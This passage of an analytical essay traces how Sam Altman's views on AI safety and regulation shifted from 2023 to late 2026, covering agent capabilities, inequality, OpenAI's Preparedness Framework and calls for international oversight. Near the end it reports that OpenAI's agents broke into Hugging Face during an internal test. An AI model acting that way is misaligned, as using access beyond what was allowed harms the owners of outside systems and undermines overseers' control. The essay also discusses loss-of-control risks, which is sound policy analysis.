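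Scores on the index have risen very fast since then. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. If we again suppose, purely for illustration, that this kind of project makes up a tenth of all paid work, that score corresponds to about 4% of all paid work from these projects alone. Altman's percentage may have been too high when he gave it, but it would be a cautious estimate now.

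### The software agent

In the essay's most concrete forecast, Altman asks readers to imagine an AI agent that can eventually do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks up to a couple of days long. It would not have the biggest new ideas, would need a lot of human supervision and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He then asks readers to imagine a million such agents, in every field of knowledge work.

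This has held up well. By late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are also as uneven as Altman expected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People also still supervise the agents closely. At Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the production code, about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

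Altman gave no date, so his timing could hardly be wrong. But many people in February 2025 would have found his prediction far-fetched, and less than two years later it is a fair description of the better agents, including their weaknesses.

### Who would benefit

Altman admits that growth may not be shared. Technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average, he writes, but greater equality "does not seem technologically determined". The balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", which might call for early intervention. As remedies, he suggests a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, and continuing to drive down the cost of intelligence.

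The Decoder called this a "naive dream of AI equality". It argued that political and economic institutions can obstruct good ideas, and that inequalities of power can survive even when nearly everyone has access to great intellectual capacity. It preferred *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which considers a basic income and other ways of sharing resources if work as we know it disappears.

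Altman's own premises strengthen the objection. He expects many goods to get much cheaper, while luxury goods and scarce resources such as land may rise in price even more sharply. Landowners would gain, and a compute budget would do little for renters. His third claim raises another difficulty. If value grows faster than any power of spending, then beyond some point a company with a thousand times another's budget gets more than a thousand times the value from AI. He was writing about society as a whole, so the claim may not apply to individual buyers. If it does, cheap AI for everyone would put the largest spenders further ahead.

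He also predicts that anyone in 2035 should be able to marshal the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025. He doesn't show how he reached this, but tenfold a year for ten years is a factor of ten billion, slightly more than the number of people alive. At fivefold a year, the lower end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, the factor is a thousand times smaller but still extraordinary, at about ten million, roughly the population of a large city.

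Labour leaders at the Grand Palais were more worried about the next few years. Christy Hoffman, who heads the international union federation UNI, warned in remarks prepared for the summit that AI would probably displace "many millions" of workers within five years, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Neither of Altman's remedies would replace a lost wage. By March 2026, he seemed less sure of having a remedy at all. He said that if it becomes hard to "outwork a GPU" in many jobs, the balance between labour and capital changes, and concluded, "I don't think anyone knows what to do" (Fortune, 2026).

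## What Altman said about safety, in Paris and at other times

In February 2025 Altman wrote more about jobs and inequality than about misuse and loss of control, the dangers governments had met at Bletchley to discuss. His public remarks on safety during the week of the summit were short, but OpenAI covered the subject in more detail in a separate statement.

### The mood in Paris

Altman told Axios that the summit had "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul. He said people were excited and were thinking, "OK, maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe." The remark is hopeful about safety rather than dismissive of it, but Altman was describing other people's mood and didn't say whether he shared it.

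OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built than in discussing safety. That may well be true of the meetings OpenAI attended. But the company had announced Stargate three weeks earlier, so it was an obvious company to ask about data centres. Leaders worried about safety could have talked to researchers or their own safety institutes instead.

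Other industry leaders favoured speed more openly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Mistral's Arthur Mensch wanted Europe and the world to adopt AI faster. Bengio, by contrast, said that, given the science, leaders needed to take AI's major risks much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Amodei wanted the next summit to focus on AI's risks, democracies' lead in the technology and the economic upheaval ahead.

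Altman sounded more like Pichai and Mensch than like Amodei. Commercial interest can't fully explain this, because Amodei was selling a similar product.

### Safety against empowerment

Altman deals with safety in two long sentences of *Three Observations*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will need more control over AI than companies have given them so far, including through more open-source models.
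2. Safety and "individual empowerment" have to be balanced, which means trade-offs.
3. OpenAI never wants to be reckless, and some of its decisions and limits on AGI safety will probably be unpopular.
4. As AGI gets closer, the general direction should still be towards empowerment, because "the other likely path we can see" is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance and control.

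The danger in the fourth step is real. A government that decides who may use the strongest models has a lot of power over everyone else, and it could gain that power in the name of safety.

But Altman offers only two futures. He leaves out the one in which people lose control of AI systems. Wider access could make matters worse in that case, because more people would be running systems that nobody can reliably control. He also leaves out the possibility that someone uses a widely available model to make a pathogen.

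It's also unclear how empowerment would prevent surveillance, since a government that wants to watch its citizens can download an open model as easily as they can. And many safety measures place little burden on individuals. Testing a model for bioweapons skills before release, or protecting it from theft, mostly burdens the company. The trade-off between safety and empowerment is greater when a model refuses requests or a company keeps it closed. Altman doesn't say which kinds of safety he would give up.

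Two months later, at the TED conference on 11 April, Altman still named loss of control as one of the big risks, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI* (2025). He also gave examples of the trade-offs he had in mind. OpenAI would release a powerful open model, knowing that some people would use it in ways he might not like, and it had already relaxed its image generator's rules on offensive content. These are modest concessions, and the second has little to do with catastrophic risk.

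Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman whether he would attend a small summit to agree on global safety limits. Altman replied that he was "much more interested" in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted, and complained that small elite summits had decided too much in the past. Users are much better placed to judge whether a chatbot is too prudish than whether the next model could help someone build a weapon.

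### What OpenAI had promised

In its statement of 7 February, OpenAI reaffirmed its commitment to Bletchley and Seoul. It called itself a signatory of both, although only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Since Seoul, it had published system cards, which describe a system's risks and safeguards, for GPT-4o, o1, Sora, Operator and o3-mini. The American and British AI safety institutes had tested o1-preview and o1 under agreements with the company. OpenAI also described a network of outside experts who look for dangerous behaviour in its models.

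Outsiders can check most of this, which makes it more useful than general assurances. But OpenAI released its deep research agent to subscribers before publishing the system card, which is its safety report. Subscribers had been using the agent for several days while OpenAI was still promising the card "before we expand access".

OpenAI also promised a new version of its Preparedness Framework, and said it would draw on insights from the summit. The existing version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and rated each risk from low to critical. The company published the revision on 15 April 2025. It made four main changes:

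- OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to the company's usage policies and its rules for model behaviour.
- It reduced the four risk levels to two. A model that reaches "high" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development as well.
- It added AI self-improvement to the main list, next to cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Nuclear and radiological threats and long-range autonomy moved to a second list, for further research.
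- It allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing and judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

The revision loosened some rules but also addressed self-improvement, which is one of the main routes to loss of control. The clause about rivals is the most worrying change, because it lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI is. A law binding every developer would reduce that pressure. But in Le Monde, Altman had asked Europe to make room for builders and had not mentioned this use for regulation.

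### Licensing, before and after Paris

Altman had once asked for such a law. In May 2023, he urged the US Senate to create a federal agency to license and audit AI models, according to Fortune (2025). Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, adds that the proposed agency could "take that license away" and enforce safety standards.

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it too.

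In the blog post *Governance of superintelligence*, published that month, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues also wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. They wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects building AI below a high capability threshold.

Altman publicly dropped the licensing idea two months after Paris. When Anderson asked about it at TED, he said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it was quite the right proposal. He still wanted external safety testing for very advanced models, but suggested the companies might design the system themselves.

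On 8 May 2025 he returned to the Senate for a Commerce Committee hearing on how to win the AI race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to copy the EU with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). In a summary above the transcript, Lima-Strong writes that Altman rejected any requirement for developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz's question was narrower. The question was also misleading, because the EU AI Act does not require developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

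Altman's answer still contradicts his 2023 proposal, since a licence is a form of prior approval. Senator Maria Cantwell also asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

But Altman agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not, and that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

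### The return to regulation

OpenAI's language on risk had become stronger by the end of 2025. Its *AI progress and recommendations* calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down at some point.

At India's AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that the world "urgently" needed regulation and safeguards for AI, as for other powerful technologies. He again suggested an international body like the IAEA, able to respond quickly as circumstances changed. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) shows that he also repeated the argument from *Three Observations*. He said that sharing control of AI would mean some things went wrong, but that this was better than the one enormous failure of permanent totalitarian control. He also raised dangers that the essay had left out, including difficult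 technical problems in making AI safe and open biological models that could help people create pathogens.

In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier AI development when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes that Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before. Later that month, Altman asked G7 leaders at Evian, France, to set global standards and told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*.

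He was more specific in a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July, where he proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, assess models' abilities and risks, and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies enforcement as the open question, because an aircraft or an enrichment plant is much easier to inspect than a training run inside a data centre.

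By then the American government was already reviewing models before release. Under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then released the models to the public in July after what it called a green light from the government. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in an interview, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). In September he confirmed that the administration had also reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that officials could have access to a model for up to 30 days, under a framework that the White House did not plan to publish. In practice this was close to the prior approval he had called disastrous, though companies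 could in principle refuse.

OpenAI also wanted Congress to pass binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asks for mandatory national safety requirements that would apply only to the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems. OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted.

Altman made the case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The day before, OpenAI had asked the US to lead work on global technical standards (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026). Altman asked governments for common standards, rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing information about them. He told companies not to train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will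 slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he named two main dangers: that people could lose control of the future to AI, and that AI could give a small group too much power. In *Three Observations* he had discussed only the second danger, and only in relation to authoritarian governments.

Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to pace itself. But in interviews covered in Stan's *Sam Altman says Trump's AI accord is a good start* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had recently paused a training run to make more progress on alignment and monitoring, and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. He also called Trump's new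 accord with AI companies "much better than nothing" but admitted that in some sense it had "no real power".

On 9 November OpenAI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron launched at a meeting that Altman joined by video. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers, researchers and policymakers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut models down, but set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak.

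### Did he change his mind?

Altman said at TED that he had dropped the licensing idea because he had learned more about how government works, and in the Senate that he had learned more about how the world works. He did not say what he had learned, so his explanation is hard to test.

OpenAI was more specific about its later move towards regulation. Lehane writes that the company decided to support some California bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". The timing fits that explanation, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, as Stanciuc recalls in reporting on the UN speech. Mistral, whose chief executive had urged faster adoption in February 2025, also signed the Paris Call. Altman was therefore part of a wider shift, which makes a purely personal explanation less likely. Either stronger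 models or a change in what was respectable for the industry to say could have changed many minds at once.

There is good evidence that Altman adapts to his audience. In 2023, when senators wanted to discuss how to control AI, he proposed a licensing agency. By May 2025, the mood in Congress had swung sharply towards little or no regulation, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025), and at a Senate hearing that month he called prior approval disastrous. Mowshowitz's post on the hearing includes one guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Altman also told the senators at that hearing, "I don't want to live in Europe either," three months after telling an audience in Berlin that he would love to build a Stargate there.

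The UN speech is harder to explain this way. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and Altman asked for international standards anyway. But he probably risked little, because he wanted America to lead the effort, his company was already cooperating with the administration's reviews, and other AI leaders were asking for similar things.

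The remaining possibility is that Altman always wanted strict oversight for the most powerful systems and a light touch for everything else. OpenAI describes its own record this way. In the June 2026 memo, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki write that "we have long believed" in an international organisation to reduce catastrophic risk. The 2023 blog post supports this claim, and it included the same exemption for smaller developers that Lehane asked for in 2026. The TED interview also fits, since Altman still wanted outside testing of very advanced models when he was saying the least in favour of regulation.

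This reading, in which Paris was mainly a change of emphasis, explains more of the record than the other two. Altman said nothing that week that directly contradicted his call for licensing. But he dropped that call soon afterwards, so his view of how to achieve his aim changed, even if the aim did not. It's unclear whether he had already changed his mind by February.

He has not proposed licensing again since. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warning of cyberattacks, biological misuse and early signs of AI speeding up its own development. The plan would make a government evaluation mandatory for the most capable models, but the evaluators' job would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). That fits badly with Altman's calls, later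 that month and at the UN, for the world to be able to slow AI development down and for companies to train only models they could show would stay under human control. Under OpenAI's plan, evaluators who were not convinced that a model would stay under human control could not stop the company from releasing it.
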